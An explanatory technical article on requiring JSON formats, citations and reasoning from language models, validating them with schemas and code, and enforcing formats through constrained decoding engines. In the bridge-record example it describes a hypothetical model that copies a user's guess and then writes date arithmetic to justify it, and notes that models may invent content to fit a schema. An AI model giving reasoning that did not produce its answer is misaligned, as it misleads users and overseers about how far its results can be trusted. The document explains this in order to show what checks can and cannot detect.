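# Requiring output formats, sources and reasoning from language models, and checking them with code

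## What is asked of the model and what code can check

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, and much of that text now goes to other programs instead of to people. For example, a company might use a model to read invoices and fill a database, which needs the amount in one field and the date in another, not a paragraph that mentions both. So developers ask the model to answer in a specific format, give its reasoning and cite its sources, and then run ordinary code over the answer to check whether it complied. Such code can determine whether the date field contains a date. It is harder to check whether the date is correct, and harder still to check whether the model got it from the invoice.

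### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but that token can still be wrong.

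A prompt works through the same mechanism. It comes first and shifts the probabilities of all the text after it. "Charles" becomes likely after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers. That alone doesn't make a model follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that received "Translate to French: The small dog" and continued with "The small dog crossed the road", which is a plausible next sentence but not a translation. Developers therefore train models further on large collections of instructions paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning). Many also use reinforcement learning on verifiable constraints, which are instructions that code can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a JSON format. A program checks each response, and training raises the probability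 of responses like those that pass.

All of this makes compliant tokens more likely but doesn't rule out the others, and a long answer has many places where an error can occur. If each token of a 200-token record had a 99.9% chance of keeping to the format, independently of the rest, the whole record would follow the format with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. This only illustrates how small risks add up, because real errors are not independent. A model with a bad formatting habit may break the format every time, while one without it may hardly ever do so.

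In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) prompted nine OpenAI and Anthropic models to answer only in a required format. He checked 2,896 first attempts with code, and 75.7% passed. When later attempts are included, failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku failed on all 475 of its first attempts, and each time it had wrapped its answer in a code fence, the row of backticks that makes code display neatly in a chat window. Haiku also accounts for 878 of the study's 1,126 failures, so the pooled rate is a poor guide to any other model.

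Models also fail at simpler requests. In the experiments of *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), fifteen models had to put their answer between a pair of tags. Twelve did so at least 90% of the time, and the other three did so 47%, 67% and 73% of the time. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found that rephrasing an instruction changed compliance even when the model, task, target and checking code stayed the same. In some cases the change was large enough to alter the models' ranking.

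*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides perhaps the clearest evidence that models can be able to meet format constraints without doing so reliably. The researchers built 1,245 conversations with one to three format constraints each, keeping only those where a strong model had satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight tries, so the tasks were possible. The best of the 14 models they then tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in only 48.4% of the conversations, and the average was 25.1%. However, the researchers selected for difficulty, and an ordinary request for three named fields is much easier.

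Developers who need more assurance than prompting gives can use constrained decoding, which excludes, at each sampling step, the tokens that would break the format. Several providers offer it, and Anthropic's documentation for its version, *Structured outputs*, explains that even careful prompting can produce unparseable text, missing fields or inconsistent types.

### JSON, schemas and validators

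The format is usually JSON, a text notation for data. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) sets it out as an internet standard. A JSON object is a list of named fields between braces. Each field holds a string in quotation marks, a number, true, false, null, a list in square brackets, or another object. A parser turns the text into data that a program can use, but it rejects text with even small errors. Red Hat, the software company, gives comments and trailing commas as typical reasons why a model's nearly correct JSON fails to parse.

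Parsing shows only that the text is JSON. To require particular fields, a developer writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values, usually in a language that is itself JSON. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the current working draft of a standard for that language, treats a schema as a grammar, a list of rules that every possible document either meets or fails. A validator is a program that checks a document against those rules. An output that parses and meets the rules is schema-valid.

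The draft requires validators to give equivalent JSON values the same result, so extra spaces make no difference. The result may depend only on the schema and the input. A separate scheme could consult outside data, but the standard doesn't cover it. For citations, this means a schema can require that a quote be a string but not that the string occur in some document.

Developers also write validators without a schema, such as a ten-line function that searches a document for a quote. These programs are deterministic, which NIST, the American standards agency, defines as always producing the same outputs from the same inputs. Where fixed rules can't decide, developers usually use an LLM judge, a second model that grades the output of the first. Xu and colleagues had three judges score identical responses and found that switching judges shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking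 of the models barely changed.

A code check can give the same result every time and still reject a sensible answer. Verma's schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. When one model had to create an identifier for an entity named after a street address, it returned `888_7th_avenue`. The validator will always reject this identifier, even though it is faithful to the name.

### One good record and five faulty ones

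An invented example makes it easier to see what such checks reach. A model receives two short documents.

- D1: "The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998 and reopened on 3 June 1998."
- D2: "The Birch bridge closed for five months in 1998."

The question is how many months the Alder bridge stayed closed. The model must return a JSON record with three fields: `reasoning`, a string; `answer_months`, an integer; and `citations`, a list in which each entry has a `source_id` and an exact `quote`. The reasoning field asks for a sentence or two of explanation. (On Anthropic's models a field that asks for the full step-by-step thinking may lead to a refusal, and the company advises asking for a short explanation instead.) Here is a good record:

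```json
{
  "reasoning": "D1 gives 3 March 1998 as the closing date and 3 June 1998 as the reopening date. March to June is 3 months.",
  "answer_months": 3,
  "citations": [
    {
      "source_id": "D1",
      "quote": "The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998 and reopened on 3 June 1998."
    }
  ]
}
```

Suppose the developer runs two checks on each record, a schema check and a search for each quote in the document named as its source. The good record passes both. Each faulty record below differs from the good one only in the way shown.

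| Fault | What the record has instead | Schema check | Quote search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number written as a string | `"answer_months": "3"` | fails | passes |
| Altered quote | `"quote": "The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998 and reopened three months later."` | passes | fails |
| Genuine quote from D2 | `"source_id": "D2"`, `"quote": "The Birch bridge closed for five months in 1998."` | passes | passes |
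| Wrong answer | `"answer_months": 30`, and reasoning that ends "March to June is 30 months." | passes | passes |
| Reasoning that did not produce the answer | no difference | passes | passes |

The string "3" is an error of form. A person reading the record would hardly notice the quotation marks, but a program that adds up closures may crash on them, or join "3" and "1" into "31". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) lists the same error among the failures observed. Code can check form conclusively once someone has fixed the rules, but the result depends on those rules. Verma ran Pydantic, a widely used Python validation library, in its default mode, which converts types where it can. It would turn "3" into 3 and accept the record, while a strict JSON Schema validator rejects it.

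The altered quote passes the schema check, which accepts any string as a quote. The quote search catches it because it also takes D1 as input, and it is as deterministic as the schema check. The answer is right and D1 supports it, but the quote falsely implies that D1 contains those words. This matters because the altered sentence makes D1 appear to state a duration that the model worked out itself.

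The quote from D2 is real and correctly labeled, and the answer beside it is correct, but the quote has nothing to do with the Alder bridge. The record therefore lacks citation support, meaning that the cited source doesn't back the claim attached to it. A developer could require the quote to contain the word "Alder". That rule would catch this record, but it would also reject a good source that reads "the bridge reopened on 3 June". In general, a person or an LLM judge has to read both to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

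The record with 30 months is valid under its schema but wrong. A maximum of 12 in the schema would reject 30 but still accept a wrong answer such as 4. Code that subtracted the two dates would catch every wrong answer, but it would also answer the question, making the model unnecessary. If the reasoning had still ended in "3 months", a program could at least have detected that the two fields disagreed. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, distinguishes invalid JSON, schema errors, reasoning that contradicts the answer, and wrong answers in a valid schema. It also points out that asking again after a parsing failure helps with invalid JSON but not with a wrong answer that parses.

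Models often return records that are valid but wrong. Singh and colleagues asked 21 models questions about supplied texts, each with a schema for the reply. On the text portion, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time but got every field right only 48.6% of the time. The best score for individual values was 83.0%. Some of these errors are harmless, because the scoring is strict. "United States" is marked wrong where the reference has "American", and so is a correct list in a different order. But the best model still scored only 88.7% on a second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and is, if anything, too lenient. Other errors would do damage. One model recorded a target market of "15 to 35 years" as "25 to 35", a mistake that can't be detected from the form of the value. In a smaller test on meeting transcripts, having the provider enforce the schema for three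 models changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

In the last row of the table, the faulty record is identical to the good record. Suppose the user had written "I think it was three months" under the question, and the model took the figure from there and then composed date arithmetic to match. The form is right, the answer is correct, the source supports it, and the arithmetic is sound, but the record lacks reasoning faithfulness because the stated reasoning doesn't reflect what determined the answer. A citation can fail in the same way if the model settled on its answer first and then looked for a document that fit. The record then has citation support, because the source supports the claim, but lacks citation faithfulness, because the model didn't use the source to reach its answer.

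A deterministic validator that reads only the record and the documents cannot tell these two records apart, because identical inputs always produce the same verdict, however elaborate the rules. An LLM judge given only the same material cannot tell them apart either. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) makes the same point about instructions in general. A word counter can check whether a text has fewer than 400 words, but the text doesn't show whether the model followed an instruction to read each file individually.

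Finding out takes an experiment, such as removing the user's remark or changing the dates in D1, and seeing whether the answer changes. Whether the experiment is worth running depends on what the record is for. It isn't needed if someone only wants the figure for this one bridge, which is right either way. But a reader who sees the date arithmetic and concludes that the model can be trusted with the next thousand bridges has been misled, because if a user guesses four months, the model may well repeat that guess.

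## Writing the format specification

There are six common ways to ask for a record like the one for the Alder bridge. Three of them only add text to the prompt, so compliance depends entirely on the model. In the other three, the provider's software can also restrict what the model writes.

| Method | What the model sees | What the system enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | a sentence naming the format and fields | nothing |
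| Examples | one or more finished records | nothing |
| Schema in the prompt | the schema, as text | nothing |
| JSON mode | any format instructions in the prompt | JSON syntax |
| Strict schema mode | the prompt, sometimes with an explanation of the format that the provider adds | the schema, as far as the mode supports it |
| Tool calling | names, descriptions and input schemas of the available tools | in strict mode, a valid tool name and inputs that fit the schema |

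A plain instruction is short but leaves a lot open. "Give the number of months" doesn't specify whether to write 3 or "3", or what to return if the documents don't give the number. An example shows the layout, including the quotation marks, but not which parts may vary. If it has one citation, it's unclear whether two would be acceptable. A schema in the prompt settles these details, and the developer can use the same schema in a validator, but including it in the prompt doesn't force the model to follow it.

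JSON mode restricts the decoder, the software that picks each token, to valid JSON. It doesn't require particular fields, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide recommends a strict schema wherever the model supports one. JSON mode also doesn't tell the model to write JSON, and OpenAI warns that without such an instruction the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. The restriction doesn't prevent this because JSON allows any amount of whitespace between elements. The API therefore returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

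In strict schema mode, the developer sends the schema separately and the provider enforces it through constrained decoding. The field's name and description, or the prompt, must still make clear that `quote` should hold an actual quotation. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format.

Tool calling, or function calling, is meant for actions. The developer describes functions that the model may request, such as a flight search, and the model replies with a function's name and a JSON object of inputs. The developer's program then runs the function. Without strict mode, the input schema guides the model but isn't enforced. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking function that needs a whole number of passengers but might receive the string "two" or "2" instead. It says the value will always be 2 in strict mode, but strict mode only guarantees that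 the value matches the schema, and a schema that requires an integer would also accept 3.

The model normally decides whether to call a tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a setting that forces it to call one. Combined with strict mode, this setting guarantees a call with inputs that fit the schema. To obtain a record, a developer can define a tool whose inputs are the record's fields and force the model to call it.

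### A schema for the bridge record

This schema describes the record from the previous section, with one addition, a way to report that the documents don't contain the answer.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One or two sentences explaining the answer."
    },
    "answer_months": {
      "type": ["integer", "null"],
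      "description": "Whole months closed, or null if the documents do not give the answer."
    },
    "citations": {
      "type": "array",
      "description": "Passages that support the answer. Empty if the answer is null.",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "source_id": { "type": "string", "enum": ["D1", "D2"] },
          "quote": {
            "type": "string",
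            "description": "Words copied exactly from the document."
          }
        },
        "required": ["source_id", "quote"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer_months", "citations"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` lists make every field compulsory. Without them, JSON Schema treats fields as optional, and even an empty object would pass. `additionalProperties: false` bans extra fields, which JSON Schema otherwise allows. Without it, the model could add a `confidence` field that the receiving program has no place for. The type `integer` rules out the string "3" and the number 2.5, so the description asks for whole months.

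An enum is a list of permitted values. Here it limits `source_id` to the two documents supplied, so the model can't cite a nonexistent D3, though it can still attribute a sentence to the wrong document. The developer has to build this list for each request. On Anthropic's platform, the first request with a new schema is slower because the schema has to be compiled, and the compiled version then stays available for 24 hours after its last use. Neutral labels such as D1 and D2 reduce this delay, because every request with two documents can use the same schema. They also keep private information out of the schema. Anthropic stores compiled schemas separately from messages, with weaker protection, and tells customers not to put patient data in enum values or field names.

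The null option matters most when the documents don't answer the question. If the type were `integer` alone, strict mode would make the model give a number even for a bridge that neither document mentions. OpenAI warns that models try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent content to do so. The schema only permits null, so the description has to explain what it means.

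Some rules are awkward to express in a schema. This schema accepts an answer of 3 with no citations, and a null answer with two citations. The developer could prevent this by defining separate "found" and "not found" versions of the record and allowing either, but OpenAI doesn't accept such a choice at the top level of a schema, so the developer would have to wrap the record in another object. Checking the answer and citations together in ordinary code is simpler.

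The order of the fields can affect the model's answer, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. If `answer_months` came first, the model would have to commit to a number before writing any of the date arithmetic, and could then only use the explanation to defend that number. With `reasoning` first, "March to June is 3 months" is already there when the model reaches the answer. The example in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* also puts `steps` before `final_answer`. A validator ignores the order, because JSON treats the fields of an object as unordered. The order probably matters less for models that think in a separate text first, since they may have settled on the number by then. Anthropic doesn't apply the format's rules to that thinking text.

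Because the citations come last here, the model picks its quotes after answering. A developer could reasonably put them first, so that the model copies out the evidence before using it.

Providers order output fields differently. OpenAI follows the schema's order, and so does Google for Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Anthropic puts all required fields first and optional ones after them. A developer who made `reasoning` optional to save tokens would therefore move it after the answer on Anthropic's models, without getting an error.

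### Field names as instructions

Field names also become part of the text on which later tokens depend. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) tested whether the wording of field names changes the answers. Seven open models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters answered problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Math500, a harder set. They had to return JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field. The reasoning field was named either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le put the long name in the schema shown in the prompt, in the schema enforced by the decoder, in both or in neither, and kept everything else the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

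| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Enforced only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 77.63 | 79.38 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 84.15 | 89.08 | 88.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38 | 77.03 | 69.83 | 76.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57 | 88.93 | 89.76 | 91.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 13.65 | 15.39 | 23.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 63.46 | 48.45 | 68.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53 | 82.18 | 76.35 | 82.79 |

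Enforcing the long name alone raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in two, and all seven 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. On Math500, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, but the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 24.0%. On GSM8K, the enforced name raised that model's accuracy by 6.4 points at temperature 0 but lowered it by 13.4 points at temperature 0.8.

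The enforced-only condition is unusual, though, because the prompt shows a field named `steps` and the decoder then forces a different name into the output. This mismatch may account for some of the losses, although Le didn't test that separately. With the long name in both the prompt and the schema, six of the seven models did better on GSM8K and on Math500 than with `steps` in both. So it seems wise to keep the two names identical and to test a renamed field like any other prompt change. The study covers one alternative wording and fairly small models, so the size of the effect in current commercial models is unknown. The long name could also lead Anthropic's models to refuse, because it amounts to a request for the full reasoning.

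Le also derives a condition under which a helpful name stays helpful once the decoder enforces the format. Suppose answers score between 0 and 1, and let R(k) be the expected score with field name k when the model writes the value freely. Let D(k) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the values it writes with and without enforcement, a measure of how much enforcement changes them. Enforcement can then shift the expected score by at most √(D(k)/2). The long name k₁ is therefore certain to keep its advantage over the short name k₀ if

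R(k₁) − R(k₀) > √(D(k₁)/2) + √(D(k₀)/2).

Le didn't measure these quantities, so the inequality can't tell us why some models gained and others lost.

### Notations more compact than JSON

JSON repeats the field names in every entry of a list, which costs tokens. Token-Oriented Object Notation (TOON) writes them once, as in a table:

```
closures[2]{bridge,months}:
  Alder,3
  Birch,5
```

The same data in JSON is `{"closures": [{"bridge": "Alder", "months": 3}, {"bridge": "Birch", "months": 5}]}`. However, models have been trained on far less TOON than JSON, so the prompt has to describe the format. In TOON, the number in square brackets must also match the number of rows, and the model has to write it before the rows.

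*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested 21 open models on producing four records in TOON, in plain JSON and in JSON with a provider's JSON mode. Each model did each task ten times, with up to three attempts at repair. The table gives the share of first attempts that were correct and the average number of tokens, including the prompt and any repairs.

| Record | Plain JSON | JSON mode | TOON |
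|---|---|---|---|
| List of users | 94.8%, 1,078 tokens | 92.9%, 556 tokens | 90.5%, 840 tokens |
| Order with items | 81.9%, 1,746 tokens | 78.6%, 1,255 tokens | 74.3%, 1,585 tokens |
| Company hierarchy | 18.6%, 3,575 tokens | 21.9%, 2,592 tokens | 0%, 2,567 tokens |
| Invoice | 90.0%, 1,723 tokens | 87.6%, 1,349 tokens | 0%, 3,626 tokens |

Across the four tasks, TOON used about 6% more tokens than plain JSON. It saved tokens on three tasks, but the invoice task outweighed those savings because every first attempt failed and each repair sent the long instructions again. All 21 models scored zero on that task in TOON, though they usually manage it in JSON, so the most likely cause is something they had in common, such as the general-purpose TOON example in the prompt. An example written for invoices might have worked much better.

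JSON mode used the fewest tokens overall, but about two thirds of its reduction relative to plain JSON comes from one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. That model used 37,705 tokens in plain JSON and failed every task, while in JSON mode it used 4,440 tokens and succeeded 75% of the time.

The records were short, and TOON's instructions use the same number of tokens however long the output is. Matveev suggests that TOON could save tokens on large tables but didn't test any. Developers who choose TOON also can't use the providers' strict modes, which take a JSON schema and return JSON.

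### What the strict modes support and guarantee

No provider supports all of JSON Schema. The bridge record's schema uses only features that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's *Structured outputs* guide all list as supported, but small additions would make it less portable.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | no, but a field may be null | yes, up to 24 per request | yes |
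| Extra fields | schema must ban them | schema must ban them | schema may ban or allow them |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Length of lists | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | minimum and maximum |
| Patterns for strings | yes | simple ones | not listed |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | yes | no | yes |
| Sign of a refusal | a separate `refusal` field | stop reason `refusal` | not listed |
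| Sign of truncation | a status or finish reason | stop reason `max_tokens` | not listed |

For example, a developer might add `"minimum": 0` to rule out a negative number of months. OpenAI and Google support this, but Anthropic's API returns an error. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description. Some then check the response against the original schema, but at least one doesn't. Depending on the provider and library, the limit can therefore be enforced during decoding, checked afterwards, or only described to the model.

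Providers also limit the size and complexity of schemas. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields, ten levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values per schema, so a developer couldn't list every document in a large archive as an allowed value of `source_id`. Anthropic limits the number of fields that accept several types, such as `answer_months`, to 16 per request, and stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds. Google gives no figures but warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas.

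OpenAI's guide promises output that always follows the schema and lists "no need to validate" among the benefits, but it also describes exceptions, mainly refusals and truncation, which apply to Anthropic as well. If a model declines a request for safety reasons, its refusal takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic still returns the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only this code would try to read the refusal as a record. If a refusal arrives partway through an answer, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises discarding the partial output.

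Truncation happens when a response reaches the token limit the developer set. The JSON then usually lacks its closing braces and doesn't parse. Anthropic counts the separate thinking text toward the same limit, so even a short record can be cut off after long thinking. Developers can fix this by retrying with a higher limit. Google's list of limitations doesn't include refusals or truncation, but its models may still produce both.

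Anthropic documents one further exception, in which the model may return an enum value with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". Nothing in the response signals the change, but a strict validator would reject the value. Labels like D1 are at little risk, since the change typically affects the first letter after a space. This exception is still a reason to run a validator even on output from a strict mode, and to ignore capitalization when comparing enum values. Google advises developers to validate values in any case, and to plan for output that fits the schema but is wrong.

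## How constrained decoding enforces a format

The strict modes rely on a program called a decoding engine. At each step, it works out which tokens would break the format and sets their probability to zero, without changing the model.

### The bridge record, token by token

First, the engine compiles the schema, which means translating it into a grammar it can follow character by character. For the bridge schema, the grammar looks roughly like this:

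```
record   = { "reasoning" : STRING ,
             "answer_months" : INTEGER or null ,
             "citations" : [ any number of CITATION, separated by commas ] }

CITATION = { "source_id" : "D1" or "D2" ,
             "quote" : STRING }
```

STRING and INTEGER stand for patterns. INTEGER, for example, is an optional minus sign followed by digits. The grammar needs no separate rule against extra fields because it allows only the fields it lists. It also leaves out the schema's descriptions. A description such as "Words copied exactly from the document" may influence the model if the provider includes the schema in the model's input, but the engine does not use it.

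During generation, the engine keeps track of its position in the grammar. The table shows some positions, leaving out optional spaces and line breaks.

| The text so far ends with | Allowed next | Ruled out, for example |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | `{` | "Here is the record", a code fence |
| `"reasoning": "` | almost any text | a raw line break |
| `"answer_months": ` | a digit, a minus sign, the start of `null` | `"`, `three` |
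| `"answer_months": 3` | another digit, a comma | ` months`, `}` |
| `"source_id": "D` | `1`, `2` | `3` |
| the last `}` | the end-of-response token | any further text |

The constraint in the first row would have prevented the code fences that spoiled every first attempt by Claude Haiku 4.5 in Verma's test. The second row shows how little the engine controls inside a string. In the fifth row, a model that was about to cite a nonexistent D3 has to write D1 or D2 instead, so an obvious error becomes one that looks like a real citation.

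The engine passes on the allowed tokens as a mask, a list with one yes or no for every token in the vocabulary. As XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding* explains, the software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity before it converts scores into probabilities. Those tokens get probability zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1. Suppose that after `"answer_months": ` the model gives `3` a probability of 0.60, a quotation mark 0.30, `null` 0.06 and `5` 0.04. The mask removes the quotation mark, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.70 gives `3` a probability of 0.857, `null` 0.086 and `5` 0.057. The model can no longer output the string "3", but the wrong answer 5 has become more likely by the same factor as the right one.

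The software then draws a token, the engine moves to the new position, and the cycle repeats. The engine blocks the end-of-response token until the last brace is written, so the model can't stop halfway through the record.

A grammar can also leave part of a response free, which allows a strict schema to be combined with free-form reasoning and refusals. An example in *LLGuidance* (Moskal, Nori and colleagues) lets a model write any text as its reasoning between two markers, then requires either an address record or a text that starts with "Sorry, I can't help you".

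### Why nesting needs a stack

A simple engine could use a finite automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. This works for a flat record, but nested records are harder because what may follow a closing brace depends on what the brace ends. The list may continue after the brace that ends a citation, but nothing may follow the brace that ends the whole record.

A pushdown automaton handles nesting with a stack. When it enters a nested object, it puts the position to resume from on top of the stack, and when the object closes, it takes that position off and continues from there. The bridge record has a small, fixed depth, so a finite automaton could handle it with separate states for each level, but the number of states grows quickly with depth. A formula in *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum of 2,048 states for JSON's two kinds of brackets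 nested up to ten deep, because every sequence of open brackets needs its own state. If a schema refers to itself, as when a comment contains replies that are also comments, the depth has no limit and no finite automaton is large enough.

Letting fields appear in any order also makes the automaton grow exponentially. With *k* required fields, it must track which ones the model has already written, and there are 2ᵏ possible combinations. The three fields of the bridge record have 8, but 20 fields have over a million. Cao and colleagues prove that a stack doesn't help, because the grammars a pushdown automaton can follow also grow exponentially. This probably helps explain why engines and providers tend to fix the order. DConstrain avoids the problem by keeping the list of written fields separately while it runs. It is designed for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once.

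### Tokens that cross boundaries

Grammars describe characters and symbols, but models write tokens, whose boundaries don't always match those of the grammar's symbols. Moskal and colleagues show how Llama's tokenizer splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them is `":"`, which closes the field name, adds the colon and opens the value. The engine may therefore have to process several grammar symbols for a single token, and all of them must be legal.

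Whether such a token is legal can depend on the stack. In the bridge record, the token `}]}`, if the vocabulary contains it, could legally close the citation, the list and the record. If the schema put the citations first, the same token would be illegal, because the record would still lack its answer. The engine's position inside the citation is the same in both cases, so it must also check the stack.

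A token can also cover only part of a symbol. If a model writes `null` as `nu` and `ll`, the engine must accept `nu` and record that only `ll` can follow.

The straightforward method is to test every token in the vocabulary against the grammar at every step, but a vocabulary can have 128,000 tokens or more. Moskal and colleagues put the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per step, depending on the model and the number of simultaneous requests. An engine that finishes within that time adds almost no delay, because it runs on the CPU while the GPU computes the next probabilities. Much of the engineering therefore goes into avoiding testing tokens one by one.

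### Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance

Outlines converts the schema into a regular expression (a pattern for text) and then into a finite automaton. It does most of the computation before generation starts. XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton. For each position in the grammar, it works out in advance which tokens are always legal, which are never legal, and which depend on the automaton's stack. Only the last group, which is usually small, needs checking during generation.

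llguidance, the engine inside Microsoft's Guidance library, does nearly everything during generation. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. After `"answer_months": `, one failed test on the letter "t" rules out "three", "two" and every other token that starts with "t". It also uses a fast pattern matcher for strings and numbers, so the slower grammar parser has to deal with only 0.1 to 1% of token checks. Moskal and colleagues, who developed it, report about 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds to start. OpenAI had switched to llguidance for its structured outputs by May 2025.

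*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025) compared engines on about 10,000 schemas from real software. Across five groups of schemas, the median compile time was 3.5 to 8.1 seconds for Outlines and at most 0.01 seconds for Guidance. In a separate setup, XGrammar took 0.11 to 0.30 seconds. Outlines doubled or tripled the time per token, while Guidance roughly halved it. A constraint can save time when only one continuation is legal, because the engine can insert that text without running the model for each token. In the bridge record, for example, it can insert `"reasoning": "` after the opening brace.

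The researchers also had Llama-3.2-1B write one output per schema, with 40 seconds for compilation and 40 for generation, and checked each output with a separate validator. The table gives the share of all schemas that produced a valid output, followed in brackets by the share among schemas that the engine accepted.

| Schemas | No constraint | Outlines | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
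| Function calls | 90% | 95% (96%) | 93% (93%) | 96% (98%) |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 59% (83%) | 79% (87%) | 86% (96%) |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 29% (40%) | 52% (66%) | 69% (87%) |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 3% (6%) | 28% (41%) | 41% (69%) |

All three engines did well on function calls, which have fairly simple schemas. On large schemas, even the best engine often failed after accepting the schema. Outlines did worse on the GitHub schemas than unconstrained decoding, mainly because it timed out. It often took between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to handle common features such as enums and limits on list length.

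Three people who worked on this benchmark also wrote llguidance, so it isn't a neutral test. It covers versions from early 2025, when OpenAI accepted only 9% of the largest GitHub schemas but produced valid output for every schema it accepted. The 9% figure is out of date because OpenAI changed engines a few months later.

*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results that favour the XGrammar-2 engine, in a comparison run by its own developers. They tested tool calling, where a request may offer dozens of tools, each with its own schema. XGrammar needed more than a second to compile these grammars, while XGrammar-2 needed about 10 milliseconds. llguidance took about 250 microseconds per token in one tool-calling format and over 1,000 in another, compared with the 50 its developers reported. These figures may both be right, because tool calls mixed with free text are a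 different workload from a single JSON schema. In a complete serving system, XGrammar-2 ran within 6% of the speed of unconstrained generation.

Part of its gain comes from reusing pieces of old grammars. When Li and colleagues drew a random set of 100 tools for each request, no complete grammar recurred, but about 80% of the component structures did. The same approach would suit the bridge schema, where a new list of documents changes only the enum. *WGRAMMAR* (2025) describes another engine, which prepares templates for structures known in advance. In its developers' test, this made compilation 175 times faster than XGrammar's.

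### What masking fixed in five small models

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) ran five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including calling functions and extracting data from a receipt. Each model did every task under three conditions: without constraints, with Outlines, and with XGrammar. The temperature was always 0.

| Model | Valid without constraints | Valid with either engine |
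|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% |

With 14 tasks, 78.6% means three failures and 92.9% means one. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by at most 3.7%. Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema, depending on the model, and took 19.5 seconds to compile the slowest schema. It also slowed generation by 9 to 13% on four of the five models.

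Masking worked best when the model wrote the right content in the wrong format. On the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as strings, such as "4.98" or "$4.98". Once the mask forced them to write numbers, all the values were correct.

Another task required two function calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without a mask, and Chavan's function-call score stayed at 0.2 out of 1. The schema required at least one call, so the mask allowed a list with only one. Raising the minimum to two would have forced a second call but couldn't have ensured that it was the right one, and the developer would have to know in advance how many calls each request needs. With XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls and received full marks, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

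### Truncation, whitespace and unsupported rules

At each step, the mask guarantees that some valid ending still exists, but not that the model will reach one before the token limit. Another sentence is always valid inside the `reasoning` string, and an ordinary engine keeps allowing more text even when only five tokens remain, so the model can keep writing until the record is cut off.

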